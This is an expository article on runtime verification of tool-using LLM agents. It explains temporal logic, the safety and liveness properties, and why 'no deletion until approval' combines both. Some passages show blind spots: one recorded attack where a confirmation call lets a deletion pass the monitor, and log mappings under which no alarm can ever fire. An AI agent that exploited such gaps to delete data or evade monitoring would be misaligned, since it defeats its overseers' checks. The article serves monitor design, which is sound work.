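# Safety and liveness properties in the runtime verification of AI systems, and why the until operator combines them

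## What does a runtime monitor of an AI system observe and check?

Runtime verification checks a computer system while it runs. A program called the monitor reads the system's events as they occur and compares them with a formal requirement. The method comes from conventional software, and researchers now apply it to agents built on large language models (LLMs), in which the model chooses which tools to call, with what arguments and in what order. A typical requirement is that the agent delete nothing from a database until someone has approved the deletion. A finite observation can refute a safety property but never a liveness property, and a requirement of the form "p until q" has a part of each kind.

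Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. A trace is the sequence of states or events that one run of a system produces, and a prefix is the finite part of it that the monitor has observed so far. The monitor may work online, alongside the running system, or offline, on the log of an earlier run. Neither requires a description of the system's internals, so monitoring also works on what Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls black-box systems, which an observer knows only through their executions. However, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues point out in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that the analysis gives precise information about one execution and none about the rest. If a monitor finds no violation in one run of an agent, a later run may still contain one, even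 on the same task.

Runtime verification developed from model checking, which determines whether every run allowed by a mathematical model of the system meets the requirement. Runtime verification checks only the run that the real system is producing, so it needs no model but proves nothing about other runs.

A runtime monitor checks an AI system against a general requirement, on whatever inputs the system receives. In testing, by contrast, an engineer chooses a finite set of inputs and compares the system's outputs with the output predicted for each one.

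*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports that verifying a whole pipeline in advance is currently impractical when the pipeline contains a large language model, which partly limits the choice between these methods for LLM agents. The survey describes runtime verification as a complement to advance verification, not a replacement for it.

It is also useful to monitor the sequence of calls, not just each call. Most guardrails for agents inspect the pending call, checking for example whether an amount is too large or a tool is on the allowed list. But Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, observe that harm is rarely visible in one call. A deletion is dangerous because nobody approved it, but the call looks the same with or without approval. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints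 for LLM Agents*, call requirements on the order of an agent's actions "temporal safety policies" and argue that current guardrails fail to prevent violations of them. Judging the final answer isn't enough either. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, describe two runs of a coding assistant that end in the same correct answer, although only one of the runs looked anything up.

### From an agent's run to a trace

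Kekatos and colleagues treat user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results as an agent's observable behaviour. The model's internal reasoning is not part of the trace, and their monitors neither read nor constrain it. Elkoussy and Perez record only tool calls, storing the tool's name, its arguments, the result and the position in the run for each one.

Temporal logic operates on atomic propositions, statements that are either true or false at each step, rather than directly on such records. *LeanLTL* (Vin and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle that must eventually come within 100 units of a car. An engineer defines a proposition p to be true at exactly those steps where the distance is below 100, and the requirement becomes "eventually p". This definition stays outside the logic, which treats p as a symbol with no connection to distance.

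Several propositions can be true at the same step, so each step of the trace is a set. If AP is the finite set of propositions of interest, a trace is an infinite sequence w = σ₁σ₂σ₃…, where each σᵢ is the subset of AP that is true at step i. A property is the set of traces that meet a requirement.

Take an agent with access to a customer database, and let AP = {read, billing, ask, approve, delete}. The first six steps of a run could be these:

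| Step | What happens | Propositions true at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants the inactive accounts cleared out | ∅ (none) |
| 2 | The agent searches the accounts table and gets 212 rows | {read} |
| 3 | The agent reads the billing records of those accounts | {read, billing} |
| 4 | The agent lists the accounts and asks whether to delete them | {ask} |
| 5 | The user agrees | {approve} |
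| 6 | The agent calls the deletion tool, which reports success | {delete} |

The monitor receives only the right-hand column. Someone had to decide what to keep there, and left out the number of rows, the names of the accounts and the wording of the question. That decision can affect whether the agent breaks the rule. At step 1, the user has already asked for the accounts to be deleted, but the table does not record this as an approval. If an engineer did count it as one, approve would go into the first set, and the agent could start deleting at step 2 without breaking the rule, even though the formula would be the same.

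Structured tool calls can be mapped to propositions mechanically. Elkoussy and Perez use a proposition that is true when the agent has called a given tool with given arguments, and Kekatos and colleagues sort tools into classes such as "destructive" by keywords in their names. Free text is harder to map. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that sits between an agent and its tools, uses a second language model as a labeler because the task description and some tool outputs are in natural language. TemporalGuard, a system described in *SoK*, likewise turns conversation messages into atomic propositions before it checks any rule. Because the rules are checked against these propositions, a mistake in the mapping can make the monitor's verdict wrong.

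Some monitors allow only one event per step instead of a set. Bartocci and colleagues note that every requirement then includes the hidden assumption that seeing one event at a step excludes all the others.

### The temporal operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions with the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", → for "if … then") and with operators that refer to later steps. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) find that temporal logic dominates the literature on specifying what agents may do. It suits rules like one of their examples, that authentication must precede access to data, because such rules concern only the order of events.

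The table gives the meaning of each operator at step i of an infinite trace. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1.

| Formula | Condition for truth at step i | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p is true at step i + 1 | p holds at the next step. |
| F p (eventually) | p is true at some step j ≥ i | p holds now or at some later step. |
| G p (always) | p is true at every step j ≥ i | p holds now and at every later step. |
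| p U q (strong until) | q is true at some step j ≥ i, and p is true at every step k with i ≤ k < j | q happens at some point, and p holds at every step before it. |
| p W q (weak until) | p U q is true at step i, or G p is | p holds at every step before q, and q need never happen if p holds forever. |

In the six-step run, X approve is true at step 4 because the user agrees at step 5. At step 1, F delete is true and G ¬delete is false. The letters p and q can also stand for whole formulas, so operators can be nested. Elkoussy and Perez write G(search → F cite) for the rule that whenever the agent searches, it must cite at that step or a later one.

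The until operator differs from the everyday word "until". If q is true at the start, p U q is satisfied immediately and p never has to hold. If q first happens later, p doesn't have to hold at that step and may continue to hold afterwards, whereas "I'll wait until noon" suggests that the waiting ends at noon. Conventions also differ between authors. Bollig starts from a strict until, which applies only to steps after the present one, and derives the ordinary operator from it.

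X needs more care than the other operators because its truth depends on what the log counts as a step. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a traffic light on which red should follow green. If the log also records a pedestrian pressing the button in between, red is no longer the next event and the requirement fails, even though the light worked correctly. Irrelevant extra events do not cause this problem for until. For example, adding any number of steps with neither a deletion nor an approval to an agent's trace does not change whether "no deletion until approval" holds.

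### Why the traces are infinite

Every operator is defined over infinite traces, although a monitor can observe only finite ones. This convention goes back to Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Earlier work on program correctness dealt with programs that start, compute something and stop, and judged them by their results. Pnueli objected that this ignored operating systems and real-time programs, for which halting is abnormal. Such programs have no final result to judge, so the requirement is instead that the system eventually grants every request, which is a claim about a run without an end.

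Like the older kind of program, an LLM agent gets a task, works on it and usually stops. Dantas and colleagues therefore define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and interpret LTL over finite traces, and Elkoussy and Perez do the same for completed logs. This is reasonable once the run is over, but during the run the monitor has only a prefix of the trace and no information about how many steps will follow or what they will be.

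The infinite reading handles this by treating the prefix as the common beginning of all the traces that could continue it. Leucker and Schallhart base their approach on this idea. The requirement keeps its meaning over infinite traces, and the monitor determines what a finite prefix already establishes about it. They illustrate the alternative with G ¬p, which means "p never happens". A monitor that reported this formula as true merely because p had not happened yet would mislead its users, since the next event could violate it.

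### The running example

The agent with database access must satisfy "no deletion until approval", or in symbols

¬delete U approve.

Leucker and Schallhart use a formula of the same shape, ¬p U init, for the rule that nothing bad may happen before a program has called its initialisation function. Three runs of the database agent show the possible situations:

- **Satisfied:** {read} {ask} {approve} {delete} … The approval comes at step 3 and no deletion precedes it. Every continuation of this prefix satisfies the formula.
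- **Violated:** {read} {delete} {ask} {approve} … The deletion comes at step 2 with no approval at or before that step. The approval at step 4 does not repair this, and neither could anything else.
- **Still open:** {read} {read} {ask} … so far. If the next set is {approve}, the trace satisfies the formula; if it is {delete}, the trace violates it. If neither ever happens, the trace also violates the formula, because strong until demands that the approval occur.

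The monitor does not need to store the trace to tell these situations apart. Strong until obeys the law

p U q = q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U q)),

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". In words, either q holds now, or p holds now and the same formula is true again at the next step. For the database agent this gives a simple procedure. If the current set contains approve, the requirement is met. If it contains delete but not approve, the requirement is broken. If it contains neither, the monitor carries the same formula over to the next step. A step with both approve and delete counts as satisfied, since p need not hold at the step where q happens. That case cannot arise in a log with one event per step.

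Kekatos and colleagues check a closely related requirement, stated about the past instead of the future. Whenever the agent takes a destructive action, an approval must already have occurred. For a single run with one event per step, exactly the same traces satisfy this formula and the weak version, ¬delete W approve. Bartocci and colleagues use "specification" for the text and "property" for the set of traces it describes, so they would call these two specifications of one property. An agent that never deletes anything and never gets an approval satisfies the weak version but violates the strong one.

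Both versions restrict deletions only until the first approval. After that step, the formula ¬delete U approve allows any number of deletions, of any data. In the six-step run, the user approved the removal of 212 inactive accounts. If the agent then deleted the entire billing table at step 7, the trace would still satisfy the formula.

A stricter rule would require an irreversible action on a record to follow an approval for that same record. Plain LTL has no variables for records, so Kekatos and colleagues use a first-order temporal logic, which can quantify over the data in the events, though their most general rules tie an approval only to the run in which it occurs. One of their worked examples is an attack from STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks on tool-using agents. The agent calls search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete, in that order. The mapping drops the two read-only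 calls and turns confirm_for_deletion into an approval and delete into a destructive action. The monitor raises no alarm on this attack because the approval comes before the destructive action.

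## What separates a safety property from a liveness property?

An agent can break the rule "no deletion until approval" by deleting something too early or by never getting an approval. The early deletion appears at a definite step of the log, but no single step shows that approval will never come. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, named the two kinds of requirement that these failures violate. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Later authors usually speak of a "bad thing" that never happens and a "good thing" that eventually does.

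Lamport studied concurrent programs, in which several processes run at the same time. Computer scientists were already proving two claims about single-process programs: partial correctness, which means that the program never stops with a wrong answer, and termination, which means that it does stop. In a note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2016), Lamport describes safety and liveness as the proper generalisations of these claims to concurrent programs. He took both words from the theory of Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent systems, where their formal meanings are quite different.

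### The definitions of Alpern and Schneider

The words "bad" and "good" are too vague to classify every requirement. For example, "the agent eventually stops deleting" could describe the end of something bad or the start of something good. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave definitions that depend only on how a finite prefix can continue. Below, w and v are infinite traces, u is a finite prefix that may be empty, and uv is the trace that starts with u and continues with v.

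P is a safety property if

∀w: w ∉ P → (∃u: u is a prefix of w, and ∀v: uv ∉ P).

Every trace that violates a safety property P has a finite prefix, called a bad prefix, whose continuations all violate P.

P is a liveness property if

∀u ∃v: uv ∈ P.

P is a liveness property if every finite prefix has at least one continuation that makes the whole trace satisfy P. A liveness property therefore has no bad prefixes. For example, "the agent eventually stops deleting" is a liveness property because any prefix can continue with no further deletions.

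Alpern and Schneider require only that the "bad thing" happen at an identifiable point and that nothing afterwards can undo it. Lamport (2019) notes in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* that a trace that violates a safety property has a shortest prefix that already violates it. A monitor can therefore report where the violation happened, for instance that the agent broke the rule at step 2, but it has no such step to report for a liveness property.

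The continuation v ranges over all traces, including those that the system cannot produce. Suppose an agent must eventually send a report, but its operator has removed the only tool for sending one. The requirement is still a liveness property, and no prefix of the run refutes it, but someone who knows the tool is missing can conclude that the agent will fail. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) makes the same point about ordinary software, where a person who knows the program can often tell, without looking at a run, that something will never happen. A monitor of a black-box system has no such information.

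### Three requirements put to the test

G ¬delete ("the agent never deletes anything") is a safety property. If a trace violates it, delete is true at some step i, and the first i steps form a bad prefix because no continuation can remove the deletion. G ¬delete is not a liveness property, because the one-step prefix {delete} cannot be extended to a trace that satisfies it.

Let report be true at the steps where the agent sends its user a report. Then F report is a liveness property, because whatever the agent has done so far, a continuation that begins with {report} satisfies the formula. F report is not a safety property, because the trace ∅∅∅…, in which no proposition is ever true, violates it even though a report could still have come after each of the trace's finite prefixes.

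The property GF a, "a occurs infinitely often", is also a liveness property, because any prefix can continue with {a}{a}{a}…. It is not a safety property, because the trace ∅∅∅… again violates it without having a bad prefix. No single step is enough to satisfy GF a, whereas one step can satisfy F report. Alpern and Schneider point out that a good thing may consist of infinitely many separate events, while a bad thing must happen at one point.

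Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. An example is "never delete anything, and eventually report", or G ¬delete ∧ F report. The prefix {delete} is bad, so this is not a liveness property, and the trace ∅∅∅… violates it without a bad prefix, so it is not a safety property. Alpern and Schneider's example is until. Only the set of all traces is both a safety and a liveness property, because a liveness property has no bad prefixes and a safety property without bad prefixes has no violations.

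It is fair to ask whether the definition of liveness is the right one. Alpern and Schneider argue that it could not be broader. If a property had a prefix that no continuation could rescue, that prefix would be a bad thing, and the property would be at least partly about safety. They also considered two narrower definitions:

- **Uniform liveness** requires one continuation that works after every prefix, whereas the ordinary definition lets v depend on u. Their counterexample is a rule that depends on the first step. If A is true there, B must eventually become true forever, and otherwise B must eventually become false forever. Every prefix can still satisfy this rule, but no single continuation suits both cases.
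- **Absolute liveness** requires that the property contain at least one trace and that appending any of its traces to any prefix give another trace in the property. This would exclude G(search → F cite). A trace with no searches and no citations satisfies that rule, but the same trace appended to {search} violates it.

They concede that nobody can prove such a definition correct, since "good thing" has no precise meaning to begin with.

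### Every property is the intersection of the two kinds

Alpern and Schneider proved in 1985 that any requirement is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof is short and shows how to find the two parts.

The safety closure of P, written cl(P), is the set of all traces w such that every finite prefix of w is also a prefix of some trace in P. It contains P and the traces that violate P but have no bad prefix. Lamport gives the example of a counter that starts at 0, repeatedly increases by 1 and eventually halts. The closure of this property also contains the trace in which the counter increases forever, because each prefix of that trace could also have come from a counter that halts later.

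Let T be the set of all infinite traces, and let L = P ∪ (T ∖ cl(P)), the set of traces that satisfy P or lie outside its closure. The theorem is that cl(P) is the smallest safety property containing P, that L is a liveness property, and that P = cl(P) ∩ L.

1. The closure contains P. If w is in P, every prefix of w is a prefix of a trace in P, namely w itself.
2. The closure is a safety property. If w is not in cl(P), some prefix u of w has no continuation in P. Any other trace that begins with u has this same prefix, so it is not in cl(P) either. Hence u is a bad prefix for cl(P).
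3. No smaller safety property contains P. Let S be a safety property that contains P, and let w be a trace outside S. Then w has a prefix u whose continuations all lie outside S. They also lie outside P, so w is not in cl(P). It follows that everything in cl(P) is in S.
4. L is a liveness property. Take any prefix u. If u has a continuation in P, the resulting trace is in L. If it has none, every trace that begins with u lies outside cl(P), by the argument in step 2, and so belongs to L.
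5. The intersection is P. A trace in both cl(P) and L does not lie outside the closure, so it can only be in L by being in P. Conversely, every trace in P is in both sets.

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, proved the theorem again in a different way and checked their proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

For G ¬delete ∧ F report, the closure is G ¬delete, because any prefix without a deletion can continue with a report and no deletions. The liveness part L contains the traces that satisfy the whole requirement and those that contain a deletion, which simplifies to F report ∨ F delete. The decomposition is not unique, because F report, which most people would have chosen as the liveness part, also works. The theorem always gives the weakest liveness part that works with the closure.

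The closure cl(P) has exactly the same bad prefixes as P. A monitor that only looks for violations can therefore check cl(P) instead of P and detect the same violations.

An engineer who writes the two parts by hand can lose this advantage. Suppose that an agent may not send a report after revoking its own access, G(revoke → G ¬report), and must eventually send one, F report. If the agent revokes its access at step 1 without having reported, it has not broken the safety rule, and no prefix can refute F report, but no continuation satisfies both. A monitor for the closure of the combined requirement raises an alarm at step 1, while a monitor that checks only the safety rule does not. Lamport calls a safety property and a liveness property "machine closed" when every prefix that satisfies the safety property has a continuation that satisfies both. The pair cl(P) and L is always machine closed.

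The theorem alone does not show that safety and liveness are the natural parts of a requirement. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property P is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided that at least two steps σ and τ are possible. The two properties are "P, or only σ from some point on" and "P, or only τ from some point on". Any prefix can continue with σ forever or with τ forever, so both are liveness properties. No trace ends in both ways, so their intersection is P. This split is useless for monitoring because neither part has a bad prefix, even when P has many.

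### Distances between traces

The original proof used topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with closeness and limits. Alpern and Schneider credit the idea to the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin. Two traces are close if an observer needs many steps to tell them apart. The distance between two different traces is 2^(-n), where n is the first step at which they differ, and the distance from a trace to itself is 0. For example, traces that first differ at step 3 are 1/8 apart, and traces that first differ at step 10 are 1/1024 apart.

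In this space the safety properties are the closed sets, which contain the limit of every convergent sequence of their members. F report is not closed. To see this, suppose the n-th trace in a sequence has a report at step n and all other steps empty. Each trace satisfies F report, but the n-th is at distance 2^(-n) from the empty trace ∅∅∅…, so the sequence converges to the empty trace, which violates F report. G ¬delete is closed because if a trace contains a deletion at step i, every trace closer to it than 2^(-i) contains the same deletion, so no sequence of deletion-free traces can converge to it. The safety closure of a property is its topological closure, the set together with all its limits.

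The liveness properties are the dense sets, which have members arbitrarily close to every point in the space. For example, given any trace w and any n, a trace that starts with the first n steps of w and then has a report satisfies F report and is less than 2^(-n) from w.

Combining two safety properties gives another safety property, because safety properties are closed sets and the intersection of two closed sets is closed. Combining two liveness properties need not give a liveness property, because the intersection of two dense sets need not be dense. For example, "from some point on, a is always true" and "from some point on, a is never true" are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both, so a monitor could reject their combination before the first step. Alpern and Schneider report that Plotkin was unhappy with their definition of liveness for this reason.

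### Invariants and decreasing quantities

The distinction originally mattered because safety and liveness properties need different proofs. To prove a safety property, one usually finds an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step of the program makes false. Lamport's example was a buffer with room for b messages, where one process puts messages in and another takes them out. He attached a statement to each point in each process, showed that no step by either process could make these statements false, and concluded that the number of messages always stays between 0 and b.

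An invariant cannot show that something eventually happens, because a program that stands still also preserves it. Showing this requires a well-founded argument, in which one finds a quantity that decreases with every step until the good thing happens. The quantity must take its values from a set in which nothing can decrease forever, usually the natural numbers.

The conventional code around a language model allows both kinds of proof, regardless of what the model outputs. Suppose that the deletion tool works only when a flag is on, that only an approval turns the flag on, and that nothing turns it off. "If anything has been deleted, the flag is on" is then an invariant, and it implies that no deletion comes before an approval. Suppose also that the code ends the run after 50 tool calls. The number of calls left decreases with each call, so the agent can't go on calling tools forever.

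In 1977 the link between the kind of property and the kind of proof was a matter of experience. Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, turned it into a theorem for properties that a deterministic Büchi automaton can describe. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite trace and accepts it if it enters accepting states infinitely often. In a deterministic one, each step leads to at most one next state. The automaton can fail to accept a trace for either of two reasons:

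- It reads a step for which it has no transition. This corresponds to a bad thing.
- It never enters an accepting state again after some point. This corresponds to a good thing that fails to happen.

To prove that a program satisfies the property, one must rule out both a missing transition and an endless stay among non-accepting states. Alpern and Schneider show that invariants are enough to rule out a missing transition. Ruling out an endless stay also requires a decreasing quantity. Proving a safety property therefore requires only invariants, while proving a liveness property requires a well-founded argument and invariants to support it.

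The automaton can also be used to test mechanically whether a property is a safety or a liveness property. Removing every state that can't reach an accepting state, then making all the remaining states accepting, produces an automaton that accepts exactly the safety closure. If the new automaton accepts the same traces as the original, the property is a safety property, and if it accepts every trace, the property is a liveness property. The automaton for F report stays in a non-accepting state until the first report, then moves to an accepting state and never leaves it. Making the first state accepting lets the automaton accept every trace, so F report is a liveness property. The automaton for G ¬delete has one state, which is already accepting, and no transition for a step that contains a deletion. The procedure leaves this automaton unchanged, so G ¬delete is a safety property.

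### Co-safety

A monitor may also want to know when an agent has definitely met a requirement. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, imagine a "ghost monitor" that keeps track, after each step, of which verdicts are still possible. For a safety property, every violating trace reaches a step at which "true" is no longer possible. For a liveness property, "true" always remains possible. They call a property co-safe if every satisfying trace reaches a step at which "false" is no longer possible. In the notation used above, P is a co-safety property if

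∀w: w ∈ P → (∃u: u is a prefix of w, and ∀v: uv ∈ P).

P is a co-safety property if every trace that satisfies P has a good prefix, meaning a prefix whose every continuation also satisfies P. Equivalently, its complement T ∖ P is a safety property. Amjad and colleagues prove that the co-safety properties are the open sets in the topology, and call them guarantee properties, the other common name.

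Co-safety and liveness overlap, but neither includes the other:

| Requirement | Safety | Liveness | Co-safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬p (p never happens) | yes | no | no |
| F q (q happens eventually) | no | yes | yes |
| GF a (a happens infinitely often) | no | yes | no |
| q (q is true at the first step) | yes | no | yes |
| p ∧ F q (p is true at the first step, and q happens eventually) | no | no | yes |

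F q is a co-safety property because the prefix that ends with the first q is good. GF a has no good prefixes, because a might never happen again after any given step. The first step decides whether "q at the first step" holds, so it is both a safety and a co-safety property. It isn't a liveness property, because no continuation of a trace that starts without q can satisfy it.

Not everyone uses "liveness" in Alpern and Schneider's sense. Amjad and colleagues point out that co-safety could also formalize Lamport's informal idea, and that van Glabbeek, one of the three, has used the term that way elsewhere. This usage has some merit, since "something must happen" describes F q better than it describes a property that no finite run can guarantee. But GF a would then not be a liveness property, although Lamport uses a formula of this form as an example of one. The decomposition theorem would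 also fail. Every finite prefix can be extended to a trace that satisfies GF a, so the only safety property that contains GF a is the set of all traces. Intersecting that set with a co-safety property just gives the same co-safety property, and GF a is not co-safety.

Alpern and Schneider mention a 1985 paper by Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck that counts "p until q" as a liveness property. They disagree because "p until q" forbids a bad thing, namely a step where p is false before q first holds.

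### Formal safety and harm

Formally, a safety property is one whose violations show up after finitely many steps. This definition does not involve harm, whereas "safe" in AI safety usually means that a system does no serious harm.

Some serious harms therefore violate no safety property. Suppose that an agent watches the alarms in a hospital ward and must eventually alert a nurse after each one, written G(alarm → F alert). If the agent never reacts to an alarm, it violates this liveness property, and a patient may die. No finite log can refute the requirement, because the formula sets no deadline and an alert could still follow. If the hospital instead requires an alert within ten steps, the same omission violates a safety property, and a monitor can detect it once the ten steps have passed. An engineer who wants a monitor to detect harmful omissions therefore has to set a deadline.

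Conversely, a safety property may concern something trivial. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example that a clock never runs backwards. Alpern and Schneider give the example that a variable x has a different value in any two successive states. They count this as a safety property, although it does not meet an earlier definition by Lamport, who considered only properties that remain true when a state occurs several times in a row. A formal safety property can even require harm. "The agent deletes the backups at step 1" is a safety property because any trace that violates it does so at the first step.

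An agent can satisfy every safety property on a list without being useful. Lamport, explaining why engineers should care about liveness, remarks that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. He admits that a liveness property is useless in theory, since a program that eventually terminates might take a billion years. But a program that never terminates certainly won't terminate soon enough, and working out why a program must eventually finish helps an engineer judge how long it will take. The database agent can satisfy G ¬delete most easily by never acting, and only a requirement such as F report rules that out.

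## Why does until contain both a safety and a liveness requirement?

Alpern and Schneider gave until as an example of a property that is neither safety nor liveness, and they identified its safety and liveness parts. They did not prove that until is neither, but two traces are enough to prove this.

Suppose a step can have both p and q, either one alone, or neither. The trace {p}{p}{p}… violates p U q because q never happens. None of its prefixes is bad, since q could still happen at the next step, so p U q is not a safety property.

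If neither p nor q holds at the first step, written ∅, then p has failed before q has happened. This one-step prefix is bad, so p U q is not a liveness property either.

For the database agent, the two cases are an endless run {read}{read}{read}… and a run that begins with {delete}.

### Splitting until into two parts

Strong until is weak until plus the requirement that q happen:

p U q = (p W q) ∧ F q.

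If a trace satisfies p U q, it satisfies p W q by definition, and it satisfies F q because p U q requires a step where q holds. Conversely, suppose that a trace satisfies both p W q and F q. By the definition of weak until, either the trace satisfies p U q or p holds forever. If p holds forever, the trace still satisfies p U q, because q holds at some step by F q and p holds at every step before it.

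F q is a liveness property. We still need to show that p W q is the safety closure of p U q, that is, the smallest safety property that contains p U q.

1. Every trace in p W q belongs to the closure. If the trace satisfies p U q, this is immediate. Otherwise p holds forever, and any prefix can continue with a step that has q. Each prefix is then also a prefix of a trace that satisfies p U q.
2. No other trace belongs to the closure. If a trace violates p W q, then p fails at some first step i, and q has not happened at step i or earlier. The first i steps form a bad prefix for p U q, so the trace lies outside the closure.

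The strong and weak versions of the database rule produce alarms at the same steps, because a property and its closure have the same bad prefixes.

Alpern and Schneider describe the same two parts in words. The safety part requires that only events of type E₁ come before the first event of type E₂, and the liveness part requires that an event of type E₂ eventually happens. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, call weak until "unless" and identify it as the safety closure of strong until. In their reading, it means that at every step, strong until can still be satisfied.

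### The liveness part is not unique

Applied literally, the decomposition theorem gives F(q ∨ ¬p) as the liveness part, rather than F q. This set consists of all traces that satisfy p U q and all traces outside the closure, which are those that violate p W q.

If a trace has no step at which q is true or p is false, then p holds forever and q never happens. Such a trace satisfies p W q but not p U q, so the theorem does not cover it. If there is such a step, p is true and q is false at every step before the first one. At that first step, either q is true and the trace satisfies p U q, or both are false and the trace violates p W q. The theorem covers the trace in both cases.

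F(q ∨ ¬p) is weaker than F q. The trace ∅∅∅… satisfies F(q ∨ ¬p) because p is false at the first step, even though q never happens.

In the running example, the two candidates for the liveness part are F approve and F(approve ∨ delete). The second, which is the theorem's version, is weaker because it requires only that an approval or a deletion eventually happen. If an agent deletes something at step 1 and never gets an approval, the run violates both the safety part and F approve, but the deletion satisfies F(approve ∨ delete). With the theorem's version, every violation of the until falls under exactly one of the two parts, which makes it convenient to count early deletions and missing approvals separately. However, it is a strange requirement to show a colleague, since an unapproved deletion satisfies it.

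Manna and Pnueli call F q the "most distilled non-safety part" of until, while their general construction, the "liveness extension", produces F(q ∨ ¬p). "Most distilled" can't mean strongest, because (p U q) ∨ GF q is a stronger liveness property that also gives p U q when combined with p W q. Unlike F q, it rejects a trace in which p fails before q holds and q then holds only once. There is no strongest version. If we remove a single trace that violates p W q from any liveness part, the remaining set still gives p U q when combined with p W q, and it is still a liveness property because every finite prefix has other continuations in the set.

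The weaker version can be the natural one, as with total correctness, which Alpern and Schneider mention alongside until. A program is totally correct if it halts with a correct answer, and they split this into partial correctness and termination. Total correctness can be written as the until formula ¬halted U (halted ∧ correct). F q then means "the program eventually halts with a correct answer", which already includes correctness, while F(q ∨ ¬p) simplifies to F halted, which is termination. So Alpern and Schneider use the theorem's liveness part for total correctness, but the stronger F q for until in general.

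The safety part of until is unique only if it is required to be the closure of the until property. For example, adding the single trace {delete}{delete}{delete}… to ¬delete W approve gives a larger set that is still a safety property. Combining this set with F approve still gives the strong until, since the added trace has no approval. But a monitor for the larger set could not raise an alarm after {delete}, because the added trace begins the same way. If the two parts must be machine closed, meaning that every prefix the safety part allows can be extended to a trace that satisfies both, then p W q is the only possible safety part, though the liveness part can still vary.

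### When until is not mixed

Alpern and Schneider write that "any property" of the until form is neither safety nor liveness. This claim is slightly too general, because p and q may be related.

If every possible step has p or q, then p U q reduces to F q, which is a pure liveness property. Every step before the first q must have p because it lacks q, so the condition on p can never fail. If p implies q, then p U q reduces to "q is true at the first step", which is both a safety and a co-safety property, but not a liveness property. A first step without q also lacks p, so the agent cannot wait for a later q.

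The exact condition, for p and q that depend on a single step, is that until is neither safety nor liveness if and only if all three of these kinds of step are possible:

- a step with q;
- a step with p but without q;
- a step with neither.

If no step can have q, no trace satisfies p U q, and the empty set is a safety property. If no step can have p without q, p implies q. If no step can lack both, every step has p or q. If all three kinds of step are possible, the two traces from the beginning of the section exist and the proof works. The proof doesn't need p and q to be fully independent, because it never uses a step with both.

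An engineer can create these exceptions by accident when deciding what the log records. Suppose the deletion tool has a required argument, "approved", which the agent must set to true for the call to succeed, and the engineer maps this argument to the proposition approve. Every step with a deletion then also has an approval, so the rule ¬delete U approve reduces to F approve. No monitor can raise an alarm for this rule, even if the user never approved anything.

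Or suppose the log keeps only approvals and deletions, one per step. Every entry that isn't a deletion is then an approval, so the rule reduces to "the first entry is an approval". An agent that waits forever adds no entries, so the log does not show the waiting that the strong until was supposed to forbid.

### Until as a co-safety property

One might object that until isn't mixed, because it is a co-safety property. In a trace that satisfies p U q, the prefix that ends with the first q is good. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, from the documentation of the temporal logic library Spot, lists "a U b" as a guarantee (co-safety) property and not as a safety property.

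The objection is correct about co-safety, but it doesn't contradict the decomposition. A finite prefix can reveal every violation of a safety property, no violation of a liveness property, and every satisfaction of a co-safety property. For p U q, a finite prefix can reveal every satisfaction and some of the violations. F q is also a co-safety property, but no finite prefix can reveal a violation of it. Knowing that a requirement is co-safe therefore isn't enough to tell whether a monitor for it can ever raise an alarm.

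Until has a place in the hierarchy of Manna and Pnueli, who sort properties by how often a good thing must happen. The good thing is a statement, α or β, about only the present and earlier steps.

| Class | Form | When the good thing must happen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G α | at every step | G ¬delete |
| Guarantee | F α | at least once | ¬delete U approve |
| Obligation | conjunctions of G α ∨ F β | a combination of the two above | G ¬delete ∧ F report |
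| Recurrence | GF α | infinitely often | G(search → F cite) |
| Persistence | FG α | at every step from some point on | FG ¬delete |
| Reactivity | conjunctions of GF α ∨ FG β | a combination of recurrence and persistence | GF search → GF cite |

Until has the guarantee form because p U q means that q is true at some step and p is true at every earlier step. The response rule G(search → F cite) is a recurrence property because it means that, at infinitely many steps, no search still lacks its citation. The obligation class includes safety and guarantee. Recurrence and persistence each include obligation, and reactivity includes every other class in the table.

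Liveness belongs to a separate classification from these classes, and Manna and Pnueli call the two classifications "in some sense" orthogonal. For example, F report and ¬delete U approve are both guarantee properties, but only F report is a liveness property. Manna and Pnueli also prove that every property in one of the five non-safety classes is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, where the liveness property is in the same class as the original. Until is an instance, since it is a guarantee property and so are F q and F(q ∨ ¬p), either of which can serve as its liveness part.

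Amjad and colleagues prove a mirror image of the decomposition theorem, in which every property is the union of a co-safety property and the complement of a liveness property. When all three kinds of step are possible, this theorem splits p W q the same way the definition of weak until does. The co-safety part is p U q, and the remainder consists of the traces in which p holds forever and q never happens. So p W q is the smallest safety property that contains p U q, and p U q is the largest co-safety property inside p W q.

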